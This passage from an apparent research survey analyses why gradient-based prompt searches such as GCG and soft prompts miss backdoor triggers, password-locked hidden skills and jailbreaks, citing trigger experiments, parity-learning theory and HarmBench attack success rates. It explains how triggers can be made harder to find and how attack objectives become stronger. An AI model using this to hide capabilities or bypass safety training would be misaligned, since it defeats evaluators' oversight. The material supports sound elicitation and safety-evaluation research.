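These experiments mostly start from the known trigger and damage it. A search usually starts from random text, and may have to change it a lot before getting any partial credit. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives an idea of how far ordinary text can be from a trigger. Its model had a backdoor triggered by prompts that showed an obsession with a fictional franchise, in this case Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated with no prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have triggered it.

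The drop in loss from a correct token may also be too small to guide the search. If one correct token lowers the loss by 0.1 and a hundred irrelevant tokens each lower it by 0.5, a greedy search picks an irrelevant one. Straznickas and colleagues found a related problem in the Trojan Detection Challenge, where only about a third of the planted triggers in the final model were local optima.

A search for one real trigger seems to get credit for blocks of tokens rather than single tokens. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon-8B, an open model with a harmless backdoor that its developers planted during the original training. Three Latin words, nine tokens long, make it switch from English to French. Reordering the words usually made little difference. The trigger worked 99 per cent of the time in the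 original order, at least 96 per cent in four of the other five orders, and 70 per cent when fully reversed.

Shuffling the individual tokens, by contrast, removed almost all of the trigger's effect. Kulumba and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured typical French tokens over English ones as its next token. The median was +5.5 with the full trigger, −0.7 without it, and −0.5 with all nine tokens in random order, so the shuffled tokens produced only about 3 per cent of the full trigger's effect. Their explanation is that the early layers first assemble each word from its tokens, which have to be in order, and then add up the words in almost any order.

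If each complete word lowered the loss by itself, a search with a vocabulary of 50,000 would need at most about 4 × 10¹⁴ tests. If the loss fell only when all three words were present, there would be about 2 × 10⁴² strings to search, of which a handful work. Kulumba and colleagues suspect that all three words are needed, but their tests of the trigger always included all nine tokens, so this is untested. They also didn't try prompts with eight of the nine tokens in place. A random shuffle is a harsher test than the last few steps of a search, because it moves most tokens at once.

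In other models, the region around the trigger is even flatter. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) reports that gradient information can mostly vanish in a wide neighbourhood of a planted trigger.

Whoever trains the model also has some control over partial credit. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could make a trigger more exact through further training. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues may have more exact triggers than an ordinary backdoor because their training included wrong passwords as well as missing ones. Some conditions give no partial credit by their nature. For example, a model could in principle respond only to the two prime factors of a very large number. Anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying, but a pair with one wrong digit fails completely.

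A trigger that has a meaning should be easier to find than an arbitrary string, because many different sentences express the same condition. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied only triggers of this kind, such as the year being 2028, and tried to infer the trigger from a known behaviour. They searched for steering vectors that produce the behaviour and then interpreted those vectors. This approach recovered triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, so meaningful triggers can also be hard to find.

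### Parity functions

As in the hard password case, a gradient can contain almost no information in a training problem that looks ordinary. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves this for parity functions. The inputs are strings of *d* bits. Someone picks a secret subset of the positions, and the label of a string depends on whether the number of 1s in those positions is even or odd. A network has to learn to predict the labels from examples.

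On random strings, a network that has learned only some of the secret positions in a parity task does no better than guessing. Suppose the secret positions are 1, 4 and 6, and the network has learned only 1 and 4. Its prediction is right when bit 6 is 0 and wrong when bit 6 is 1, so it is right half the time.

The theorem measures how much the gradient depends on the secret. Hold the network's weights *w* fixed, compute the gradient of the training loss *F* for every target function in a collection *H*, and take the variance of those gradients. If the functions in *H* are uncorrelated with one another, as different parities are, then for common losses

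Var(H, F, w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|.

|H| is the number of functions in the collection, and G(w) is an upper limit on how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. There are 2^d parity functions on *d* bits, so at *d* = 30 the bound is G(w)² divided by about a billion, and the gradient is practically the same whichever subset is the secret one. The bound holds for any architecture.

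In the accompanying experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer, large enough to represent every parity function. Its accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as *d* grew, and was no better than chance at around *d* = 30. They attribute the failure to uninformative gradients rather than local minima.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) notes that this result does not prove that gradient training can't learn parities, because the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) conjectures that a carefully chosen starting network would make random parities learnable in reasonable time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' formal argument also assumes that each gradient has a tiny error, smaller than a computer's rounding error but large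 enough to hide the differences between targets.

The theorem also concerns training, which changes the weights, so it doesn't transfer directly to prompt search, which keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. If a model solved puzzles only when the prompt contained an even number of words from a secret half of the vocabulary, about half of all random prompts would work, so an evaluator could find one without using a gradient.

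The underlying reasoning still applies. Suppose there is one locked model for each possible five-token password, and the models are otherwise identical. If the loss and gradient at some prompt are the same for nearly every model, an evaluator who computes them learns almost nothing about which model they have. This is the hard password case, and a more precise gradient or a larger model wouldn't help.

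Real locked models differ from that family in where the secret is. When a network is learning a parity, the secret is in the training data and not yet in the network. A locked model has already learned its password, so its weights must contain it in some form, and the gradient passes through those weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that agrees with a user's wrong suggestions after a short trigger phrase. The model's ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it, but the paper reports that the trigger is legible in the weights. The parity result therefore shows that an exact gradient can be useless, but not that the gradients of a particular locked model are.

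### Local minima in a search for features

The most detailed recent evidence on where GCG runs end up comes from a study that used prompt search for a different purpose. Cardoso and colleagues looked for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature, a direction in a model's activations that tends to respond to one kind of text, such as text about magnets. They took 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They already had passages from a large body of text that strongly activate each feature, so they could compare the activation a search reached with the activation real text produced.

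To measure the effect of chance, they ran GCG several times from the same starting prompts on 50 features, most of them hard. The runs differed only in which swaps were randomly drawn. The final activations still varied, with a median range of 20 per cent of the activation from the best known passage. The starting point also mattered. Starting prompts written by the model did better than random tokens in 62 per cent of comparisons.

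Cardoso and colleagues conclude that GCG tends to fall into different local minima depending on the path it takes. That is plausible, but some of their runs may have stopped before reaching any minimum. The runs lasted 50 rounds, a tenth as many as Zou and colleagues used, and Cardoso and colleagues don't report testing every single-token swap in the final prompts.

Their check of the gradient estimates supports this second reading. Among the tokens GCG proposed, improvements were about equally common across the gradient ranking, although the largest were concentrated near the top. When they drew replacement tokens from the model's own predictions instead, many of the helpful ones ranked poorly by gradient. The worst-ranked of these, which GCG's shortlist would leave out, were mostly punctuation and formatting.

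Some features respond to just one token in the vocabulary, which Cardoso and colleagues compare to a needle in a haystack. A gradient search may miss such a feature because no other token partly activates it. Trying every token would find it, with one test per token.

GCG usually produces gibberish, so they also tested a penalty on unnatural text, which might have smoothed the loss and removed some of the narrow dips. Stronger penalties made the results worse.

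Their own algorithm, ADAPT, first grows several groups of prompts token by token, keeping the best at each stage. Then it alternates between GCG's swaps and swaps drawn from the model's predictions, keeping the groups apart so that variants of one early success don't replace all the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of the features and GCG did better on the remaining 29.6 per cent, so each method missed better prompts that the other found.

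These figures may overstate how hard it is to find a capability. Cardoso and colleagues note that several different mechanisms inside the model can produce a behaviour, so a search for one has more ways to succeed than a search for a feature, which has to activate one particular direction.

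## The gap between continuous vectors and real tokens

GCG and soft prompts both treat a token's embedding as a point in a continuous space, because gradients exist only there. Almost no points in that space correspond to real tokens. Dropping the requirement that every slot hold a real token makes the problem easier, and optimisation researchers call this kind of simplification a relaxation. The search then finds solutions to a slightly different problem, and an evaluator has to work out what can be inferred from them about text.

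### Two errors that look the same

Let L_soft be the lowest loss that any vectors in the free slots can reach, and L_hard the lowest that any real text can reach. The embeddings of real tokens are vectors too, so L_soft is never higher than L_hard. The relaxation gap is the difference:

gap = L_hard − L_soft.

Suppose a search finds the best possible vectors, with a loss of 0.1. The evaluator rounds each vector to a nearby token, and the resulting text has a loss of 3.2. If the best text has a loss of 0.4, the relaxation gap accounts for only 0.3 of the increase, and rounding to the wrong text accounts for the other 2.8. But the evaluator measures only the 0.1 and the 3.2, so they can't tell this case from one where no text has a loss below 3.2.

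If the gap is large, the soft prompt overstates what someone who can only type could get out of the model. But if the rounding is the problem instead, a working text exists and the search has missed it.

A model can do things in response to a vector that it doesn't do in response to any single token. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got 24,426 different continuations. By adjusting a single free vector, they found 46,812 different continuations of ten tokens, without trying to find them all. More than 22,000 of these therefore can't come from any single token, though a longer text might still produce them.

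Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, compared hard and soft searches on the same objective. Akar took a steering vector that makes small open models answer English prompts in German and recorded the activations it causes just before the reply. The goal was to find a 20-token suffix that causes similar activations without steering. The hard search used a version of GCG to choose real tokens, and the soft search used gradient descent to optimise free vectors. The table shows how many of 30 prompts got a German answer.

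| Model | Strength of the steering vector | Real tokens | Free vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80% | 93% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 97% | 70% |

When Akar rounded the free vectors to the tokens most similar in direction, the suffixes produced no German answers. The search over real tokens had found working suffixes for most prompts, so the rounding caused the failure.

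The restriction to real tokens can't fully explain why free vectors do better, although Akar attributes their advantage to it. On Gemma, the search over real tokens failed on 14 prompts at strength 1 but on only 4 at strength 2. So at least ten of the 14 had a working 20-token suffix that the search at strength 1 missed. For those prompts, the relaxation gap, measured by behaviour, is zero. Comparing a soft search with a hard one measures the difference between what the two searches found, which probably overstates the gap when the soft search did well.

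The low figure for free vectors on Qwen at strength 2 came from empty outputs. Akar suspects the steering vector was too strong and drove the activations to extreme values.

### Three ways to relax a prompt

The simplest relaxation lets each slot hold any vector *v* and rounds at the end. If E(t) is the embedding of token *t*, the rounded token is

t* = the token t that makes ‖E(t) − v‖ smallest.

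In the earlier miniature example, "the" is at (0.2, 0.4) and "exam" is at (0.7, 0.2). One gradient step of size 0.1 leads from "the" to (0.4, 0.3), which is still closer to "the", so rounding leads back to "the". A second step in the same direction from (0.4, 0.3) leads to (0.6, 0.2), which rounds to "exam".

PEZ rounds during the search as well. At each step it rounds the vectors to tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and uses that gradient to move the unrounded vectors.

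Maus, Wong and colleagues (2023) also search over vectors in *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models*, but they score only the rounded text. Every score is therefore for a usable prompt, and rounding can't spoil the final result. But the score changes only when a vector moves far enough to round to a different token, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Maus and colleagues used optimisers that need no gradient, on prompts of four to six tokens.

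The second relaxation fills each slot with a mixture of tokens. The slot's vector is

v = p₁E(1) + p₂E(2) + … + p_V E(V),

where V is the size of the vocabulary, no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The possible sets of weights form a shape called a simplex. With three tokens it is a triangle, with a pure token at each corner.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2024) searches this space with gradient descent. When a gradient step takes the weights outside the simplex, for example to (0.9, 0.5, −0.1), the algorithm moves them to the nearest point on it, here (0.7, 0.3, 0). This often sets weights to exactly zero, so most tokens soon drop out of the mixture.

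The search also needs some pressure towards single tokens. One option is to add a penalty to the loss, such as a multiple of

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_V²),

which is zero for a pure token and grows as the mixture spreads out. Geisler and colleagues use this same quantity, the Gini index, as a limit instead of a penalty. If the limit is 0.32, the weights (0.7, 0.3, 0) are too spread out at 0.42, and the algorithm moves them to (0.8, 0.2, 0). After every step it also takes the token with the largest weight in each slot, computes the loss of that text, and remembers the best text so far.

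This method worked about as well as GCG and ran faster. On Vicuna, it got the model to agree to a request within 60 seconds in 87 per cent of cases, against 83 per cent for GCG and 40 per cent for GBDA. Continuous search over prompts can therefore work, even though PEZ and GBDA scored zero in the tests by Zou and colleagues. Adding the limit on spread lowered the average loss only from 0.085 to 0.078, which is within the margin of error, and Geisler and colleagues credit most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. They also report that the search sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better text.

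GBDA uses the third relaxation, Gumbel-softmax sampling. It keeps a score θᵢ for each token in each slot, adds random noise gᵢ, and turns the results into weights:

pᵢ = exp((θᵢ + gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T).

The temperature T controls how close each sample is to a single token. If two tokens have noisy scores of 1.2 and 1.6, their weights are 0.40 and 0.60 at a temperature of 1, but 0.02 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1. So at a low temperature, each sample is nearly a real prompt but still has a gradient with respect to the scores.

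The search then lowers, roughly, the average loss of the prompts it samples. This can get it past a point where single swaps fail. In the greeting example from the previous section, "good morning" had a loss of 2.0, "guten morning" 2.6, "good Morgen" 2.4 and "guten Morgen" 0.3. If the first slot is "guten" with probability *a* and the second is "Morgen" with probability *b*, the average loss is

2.0 + 0.6a + 0.4b − 2.7ab.

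When both probabilities are 0.5, raising either one lowers the average, so the search moves toward "guten Morgen". When both are 0.1, raising either one increases the average, so the search ends at "good morning", as a search by single swaps would.

Geisler and colleagues point out that, in this method, a low temperature makes each sample put nearly all its weight on one token, even when two tokens have nearly equal scores. The samples can then alternate between the two. If the evaluator picks the top-scoring token in every slot, the resulting prompt may do much worse than the samples did on average.

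### How far the solutions are from real tokens

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, measured how well optimised vectors survive rounding. They trained two vectors for the same objective from different random starts, on a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. Each vector filled a single slot in front of the input. They then evaluated points along the straight line between the two:

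e(α) = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂, with α running from 0 to 1.

The loss was low and fairly stable near both ends of the line, so each vector still worked after small changes. When Zhang and colleagues rounded every point to its nearest token, the loss jumped and stayed high along the whole line, including at the two ends, where the unrounded vectors had worked. They conclude that rounding moves a vector too far for it to keep working.

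That explains why the rounded prompts failed, but it doesn't show that every token would fail, because the line passes near only some of the vocabulary. With a single slot, an evaluator could find out by testing every token, but testing every combination becomes impossible with even a few more slots.

Free vectors can also drift far from anything in the vocabulary. In the OpenAI paper *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) optimised soft tokens to make o1 reasoning models give chosen wrong answers to mathematics problems. The vectors grew to more than 1,000 times the length of the original embeddings. A vector that long is at least 999 ordinary embedding lengths away from any token of ordinary length, so there is little reason to expect the nearest token to have a similar effect.

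Zaremba and colleagues also tried shrinking the vectors back to the average embedding length every few steps. This made the optimisation harder, and they were less confident that they had found the strongest possible vectors. A single vector of normal length still ended up relatively far from all real tokens. So a length limit doesn't solve the rounding problem, and it may also make the search miss capabilities. Mixtures don't need such a limit, because a weighted average of embeddings is never longer than the longest of them.

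### The error in GCG's estimates

GCG keeps the prompt as real tokens throughout the search, so it has no final rounding step. It still relies on a relaxation when it uses the gradient to select candidate tokens to try.

The guess comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature there. Let *e* be the embedding of the current token, *e′* that of a possible replacement, and *d* = *e′* − *e* the difference between them. If *g* is the gradient at *e* and *H* the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes themselves change, then

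L(e′) = L(e) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd + smaller or larger terms of higher order.

GCG keeps only the first two terms. The predicted change in loss is therefore

g·(e′ − e),

the gradient times the difference between the two embeddings. For the swap from "the" to "exam" in the miniature example, the gradient is (−2, 1) and the difference is (0.5, −0.2), so the predicted change is −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2. GCG can skip subtracting *e* when it ranks tokens for one position, since g·e is the same for all of them.

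Suppose the gradient predicts that some other swap will lower the loss by 0.8, but the curvature term is +1.1. If the higher-order terms are negligible, the loss actually rises by 0.3. The gradient is still correct about small steps. After a fraction *s* of the way to the new token, the change in loss is

−0.8s + 1.1s².

A quarter of the way from the current token to its replacement, the loss has fallen by about 0.13. It is lowest at about 36 per cent of the way and returns to its starting value at 73 per cent. A soft prompt could stop at the lowest point, but GCG has to go all the way to the replacement token.

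*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao et al., 2024) gives this as the reason AutoPrompt and GCG test large batches of candidates. HotFlip, an earlier method, took the token with the best estimate without comparing it with others, so it could accept a swap like this one, which GCG's exact tests would normally reject.

But testing corrects only estimates that are too optimistic. Suppose the gradient estimate is that swapping in a token will raise the loss by 0.2, and the curvature term is −1.5. The swap would lower the loss by 1.3, but GCG never tests it because the token doesn't make the shortlist.

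The shortlist is also narrow. With the settings of Zou and colleagues, GCG shortlists 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, which leaves out more than 99 per cent of a 32,000-token vocabulary at each position. It then tests at most 512 of the 5,120 shortlisted swaps in a round. Cardoso and colleagues found that some of the helpful tokens with poor gradient ranks were punctuation and formatting, which suggests that the shortlist leaves out good swaps in real searches.

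Wu and colleagues tried to make the estimates more accurate by considering only nearby tokens. Their algorithm looks for glitch tokens, which a model can't reliably repeat. In each round it estimates scores for the 32 tokens closest to the current one, then calculates exact scores for the best eight. On average, it found about 10 per cent more glitch tokens than the better of two earlier methods. Those methods didn't use gradients, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restriction to nearby tokens helped. The restriction also limits prompt search, which can't try a useful token far from the current one until it has moved closer to it.

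### Whether a soft prompt can reach every behaviour

If a text elicits a capability, then a soft prompt of the same length in the same position can too, because it can copy the text's embeddings. So when a password unlocks a capability, there is always a soft prompt covering the password's position that unlocks it as well. The limits of soft prompts matter for behaviours that no text would elicit but that someone with access to the weights might bring out.

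Petrov and colleagues studied these limits through prefix-tuning, which puts learned vectors in front of the input at every layer. A soft prompt does this only at the first layer. Prefix-tuning can do everything that a soft prompt in the same position can do, and more, so if prefix-tuning can't produce a behaviour, the soft prompt can't either.

Their argument concerns attention, the part of a layer that moves information between positions. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from the positions it can see, with weights that add up to 1. Let A_ij be the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* without a prefix. If a prefix of one vector takes a share aᵢ of the attention, the new weight is

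A_ij(1 − aᵢ).

For example, if a word gives three others the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the prefix takes half of the attention, the weights become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much attention as the second. No prefix can change that ratio within the layer. If *tᵢ* was the head's output before, its new output is

aᵢ·b + (1 − aᵢ)·tᵢ,

where *b* is a fixed vector that depends on the prefix and not on the input. The prefix pushes the output in a fixed direction, and the input affects only how hard it pushes. Fine-tuning can change the attention weights themselves.

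Petrov and colleagues tested this on small networks that they had trained on simple tasks with lists of digits.

| What the network had learned | Task for the prefix | Accuracy with the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Sort in ascending order | Sort in descending order | 0% |
| Sort either way, add 1, add 2 | Any one of these four | 90–98% |
| The same four tasks, in a deeper network | Sort in ascending order and add 1 | 93% |
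| The same four tasks, in a deeper network | Replace each digit with how often it occurs | 1% |

Full fine-tuning taught the first network to sort in descending order with 85 per cent accuracy. The counting task was also learnable. In a four-layer network trained on the same four tasks, a small weight update reached 92 per cent on counting, while a prefix with the same number of adjustable values scored 0 per cent.

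Petrov and colleagues suggest that when prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill that the task needs. That inference would have been correct for every row of the table. However, nobody had trained these networks to hide anything, and Petrov and colleagues leave open how far their results apply to large models. Their proof also doesn't cover soft prompts placed after the input, because a suffix's deeper activations depend on the text before it.

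The limit on attention is also weaker in a deep network than in a single layer. A prefix that shifts the output of one layer changes the input to the next, and so can change the attention there. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially altered the attention patterns of large language models, and that longer prefixes altered them more. The prefixes still performed badly, and the paper suggests a different cause, a trade-off in which a short prefix has little influence on a long input, while a long prefix takes attention away from the input.

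A later theorem seems to contradict this. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function when given the right prefix. A single attention head is enough for ordinary continuous functions. They also give bounds on the prefix length needed for a given precision.

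The theorems are compatible because they concern different weights. Under the 2024 theorem, there are some weights with which a prefix can produce any such function. The 2023 result applies to whatever weights training has produced and limits what a prefix can change. A network with the right weights doesn't need new attention patterns, because it can read the required function out of the prefix. The 2023 paper includes a simple construction in which one vector stores a table of replies, with one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the network looks up the right entry. Petrov and colleagues note that trained transformers don't work like this in practice. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), a survey, adds that the power of prompting to approximate discrete functions remains unexplored, although a language model's inputs and outputs are discrete.

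These constructions matter more for interpreting a successful search than a failed one. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that even an untrained attention layer with random weights can approximate any reasonably smooth function, given a suitable soft prompt. The prompt makes the layer act like kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new input by averaging known outputs for similar inputs. An untrained layer has no skills to elicit, so everything specific to the task comes from the prompt.

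Testing on new problems is therefore a weaker safeguard for a soft prompt than for a short text, because kernel regression also works on unseen inputs. An evaluator could run the same search on a model known to lack the skill to measure how much of the skill the vectors supply by themselves. Hsu and Lai found a trade-off between the length of the vectors, the number of vectors and the width of the network, so limiting the vectors' length and number should reduce how much skill a prompt can add.

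Soft prompts cannot produce every behaviour in a model with fixed weights. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that for a single-layer transformer, under certain assumptions, there is a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt can make the network reproduce. The examples share a token, and the network's outputs for that token are too closely related for the prompt to set them separately.

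*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found a similar limit in trained networks. The networks had learned to predict flips of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the new task used only two particular coins. An ideal predictor for the new task treats both biases as possible until the flips show which coin it is. But if a predictor starts by treating all biases as equally likely, a sequence of flips can only concentrate probability around one bias. Soft prompts improved the predictions but couldn't make them optimal. Fine-tuning is less limited because it can change how the network updates its predictions after each flip.

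## Badly chosen objectives and behaviours that take many steps

A search can reach the lowest loss in its search space and still miss the capability, because the loss is usually a stand-in for success at the task. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, Straznickas and colleagues also entered a track where teams had to get a safety-trained Llama-2 model to do things it normally refuses. They decided against the natural objective, a classifier's verdict on each reply, because of problems that affect almost any search for a capability.

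A classifier needs much of a reply to judge it, and the model generates the reply one token at a time. GCG usually tests 512 candidate prompts per round, so each round would take about 100,000 generation steps if the replies were 200 tokens long. Scoring a text the evaluator wrote in advance takes one forward pass per candidate, because the model can process all the known tokens at once.

Gradients also don't pass through the choice of a token. Suppose a model always writes its most likely next token, and after "7 × 8 =" it gives "54" a probability of 0.45 and "56" a probability of 0.40. A small change to the prompt's embeddings raises "56" to 0.41. The model still writes "54", so the pass/fail verdict doesn't change and its gradient is zero. When "56" overtakes "54", the verdict jumps from fail to pass, and the gradient is undefined at that point.

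The rise from 0.40 to 0.41 was progress, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't show it. Straznickas and colleagues note that changing one word can turn a refusal into compliance, while other changes may bring a prompt closer to working without changing the reply.

### Fixed openings and reference answers

The target text in the usual stand-in can be a short opening, such as an agreement to help, or a full reference answer.

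Forcing a model's opening words does not always make it do the task. Straznickas and colleagues often got Llama-2 to begin by agreeing, only for it to decline in the next sentence, sometimes after it had started on the task. Longer openings led to the behaviour more often but were much harder to force. The researchers also tried to match the model's activations to those on sample texts showing the behaviour, but this objective was noisy because the activations shifted whenever the model's continuation changed.

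*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 1.1 7B, a small open chatbot. GCG raised the probability of the chosen opening above 60 per cent, but the model then completed the reply harmlessly.

Those models were refusing, and the opening of a response may be an even worse guide when a model is hiding a skill. A password-locked model that imitates a weak programmer may begin its bad programs with the same words as its good ones. The opening is then already likely before the search begins, so lowering its loss further does nothing to unlock the skill.

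A full reference answer has a different weakness, which is that most tasks have many correct answers. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) writes the probability of success on a question *x* as a sum over the set C(x) of all correct answers:

P(success | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over every y in C(x).

The likelihood of a reference answer is just one term of this sum, and it can rise while the sum falls. Take two made-up prompts:

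| | Probability of the reference answer | Probability of all other correct answers | Success rate | Loss on the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 2% | 1% | 3% | 3.9 |
| Prompt B | 0.1% | 59.9% | 60% | 6.9 |

A search that lowers the loss on the reference answer ends at prompt A. The problem is worse for long answers. If a model gives every token of a 300-token program a probability of 0.9, the exact program has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, even if nearly all the variations would run correctly.

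For some capabilities, the evaluator can't write a correct answer. Geisler and colleagues expect this to become more common, and argue that targets written by people are unlikely to be enough to find misbehaviour in more capable models. But checking an answer is often easier than writing one. For example, an evaluator who couldn't write a program may still be able to test whether it works.

### Weighting the least likely token

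Even when the evaluator has the right target text, the ordinary likelihood may be the wrong way to score it. Let *n* be the number of tokens in the target, and let

ℓᵢ = −log p(token i | prompt and earlier target tokens)

be the loss on token *i*. The ordinary objective is the sum of these losses, so a drop of 0.1 counts the same whichever token it comes from. But if the model always writes its most likely token, a single unlikely token in the target is enough to send the reply off course.

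Suppose the target has ten tokens. One prompt gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 each and the tenth 0.01. Another gives each of the ten a probability of 0.6.

| | Nine tokens at 0.99, one at 0.01 | All ten tokens at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the losses | 4.7 | 5.1 |
| Largest single loss | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Soft maximum of the losses (ω = 1) | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Does the model write the target? | Almost certainly not | Yes |

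The sum favours the prompt that fails. The other prompt gives every target token more than half the probability at its position, so no other token can be more likely there.

Straznickas and colleagues therefore started from the largest single loss. Used directly, it has a drawback, because its gradient comes from one token and ignores what happens to the rest. They replaced it with a soft maximum known as the mellowmax:

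mm(ℓ) = (1/ω) · log[(e^(ωℓ₁) + … + e^(ωℓₙ)) / n].

If M is the largest loss, the sum inside the brackets lies between e^(ωM) and n·e^(ωM). The mellowmax therefore lies between M − (log n)/ω and M. As ω grows, it approaches the largest loss, and as ω shrinks towards zero, it approaches the plain average. Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients of the single losses, with the weights

wᵢ = e^(ωℓᵢ) / (e^(ωℓ₁) + … + e^(ωℓₙ)).

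At ω = 1, each token's weight is inversely proportional to its probability. In the example, the token at 0.01 gets 92 per cent of the weight and the other nine get less than 1 per cent each. In a plain average, each of the ten would get 10 per cent.

Straznickas and colleagues report that the new objective "dramatically increased" their optimiser's performance at forcing target strings, but they give no figure for this change alone. If they are right, the same optimiser could have failed to force a string with the ordinary likelihood but succeeded on the same model with the new objective.

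The soft maximum suits a model that always writes its most likely token. If the model samples its tokens instead, the sum is the right measure, because the first prompt then produces the target 0.9 per cent of the time and the second only 0.6 per cent. A better method of making the model write a target text also doesn't help if that text is a poor proxy for the task.

### Scoring sampled answers

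An evaluator who can check answers but not write them can still compute a gradient. The true objective is still the expected score J(z), here written as a sum:

J(z) = Σ P(y | z) · U(y), summed over all texts y,

where U(y) is 1 if the text passes the check and 0 if it fails. Only P depends on the prompt, and the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P. So

∇J(z) = Σ P(y | z) · U(y) · ∇log P(y | z) = the average of U(y) · ∇log P(y | z) over sampled texts.

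This is the score-function gradient, which the REINFORCE algorithm uses. It doesn't require a slope for the check or for the choice of a token. The model generates some texts, the evaluator checks them, and backpropagation then computes how the prompt affects the probability of each text, as it does for a fixed target.

Geisler and colleagues used this gradient in GCG. They weight each text by its score minus the average score of the other texts in the batch. If one of four texts passes, its weight is 1 and each of the others has a weight of −1/3, so the search makes the successful text more likely and the failed ones less likely. The fixed opening is a special case in which the only sample is always the opening itself, with a score of 1.

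They tested both objectives on 200 tasks from HarmBench, a collection of requests that models are supposed to refuse. GCG could change 20 tokens and ran for 500 rounds in each case, and a second language model judged the replies.

| Model | Success with a fixed opening | Success with sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
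| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

Both searches covered the same suffixes, so on Llama 3 at least 38 per cent of the tasks had a working suffix that the fixed-opening search missed. The true figure may be a little lower, because the same judge scored replies during the search and gave the final verdicts, so the search could exploit the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues found no systematic problem in a random selection of replies. A round with sampled replies takes longer, but the new objective still did better at most time budgets on Llama 3 when they ran the fixed-opening search for 5,000 rounds.

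On a version of Llama 3 with extra training against such attacks, the fixed opening succeeded on 2 per cent of the tasks and the sampled objective succeeded on 23 per cent. The first result alone would make the model look almost completely robust.

The objective also mattered more than the gradient. When Geisler and colleagues picked token swaps at random and used the new objective only to choose the best one, the search did much better than ordinary GCG on Llama 3. Ben-Tov and Sharif similarly found that a search with random numbers in place of the gradient did almost as well as GCG.

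### Ten steps at 30 per cent each

A score-function gradient needs sampled successes. Geisler and colleagues had few at the beginning of a search, so they seeded the samples with the fixed opening. Adding one random reply left success on Llama 3 at about 35 per cent. Success rose to 56 per cent when they also kept a successful reply in the batch after finding one, and to 73 per cent when they added the model's most likely reply.

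With tasks that take many steps, the first success may never come. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model does each one correctly with probability 0.3, and one mistake ruins the attempt. The probability of success is

p = 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000059,

or about one in 170,000 attempts. If every attempt in a batch gets the same score, subtracting the average leaves nothing, and the gradient estimate is exactly zero. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, give the probability of this for a batch of N attempts as

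p^N + (1 − p)^N.

A batch of 64 attempts has a 99.96 per cent chance of containing no successes, so only about one batch in 2,600 provides any signal. A search of 500 rounds with 64 attempts each has a 17 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

The true objective has a slope here. If a new prompt raises the first step from 0.3 to 0.9, the probability of success triples. The logarithm of J is the sum of the logarithms of the ten step probabilities, so improving any step raises it, as each correct token does in the easy case of the five-token password. But the evaluator can't measure the improvement with batches of 64 attempts, because a batch will almost always contain no successes whether the success rate is one in 170,000 or one in 56,000. Song and colleagues prove that it takes on the order of 1/p attempts to tell whether a small change in a given direction helps or hurts. They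 analyse gradients with respect to the weights during training, but this step of the argument only requires that failed attempts score zero, so it also applies to prompts.

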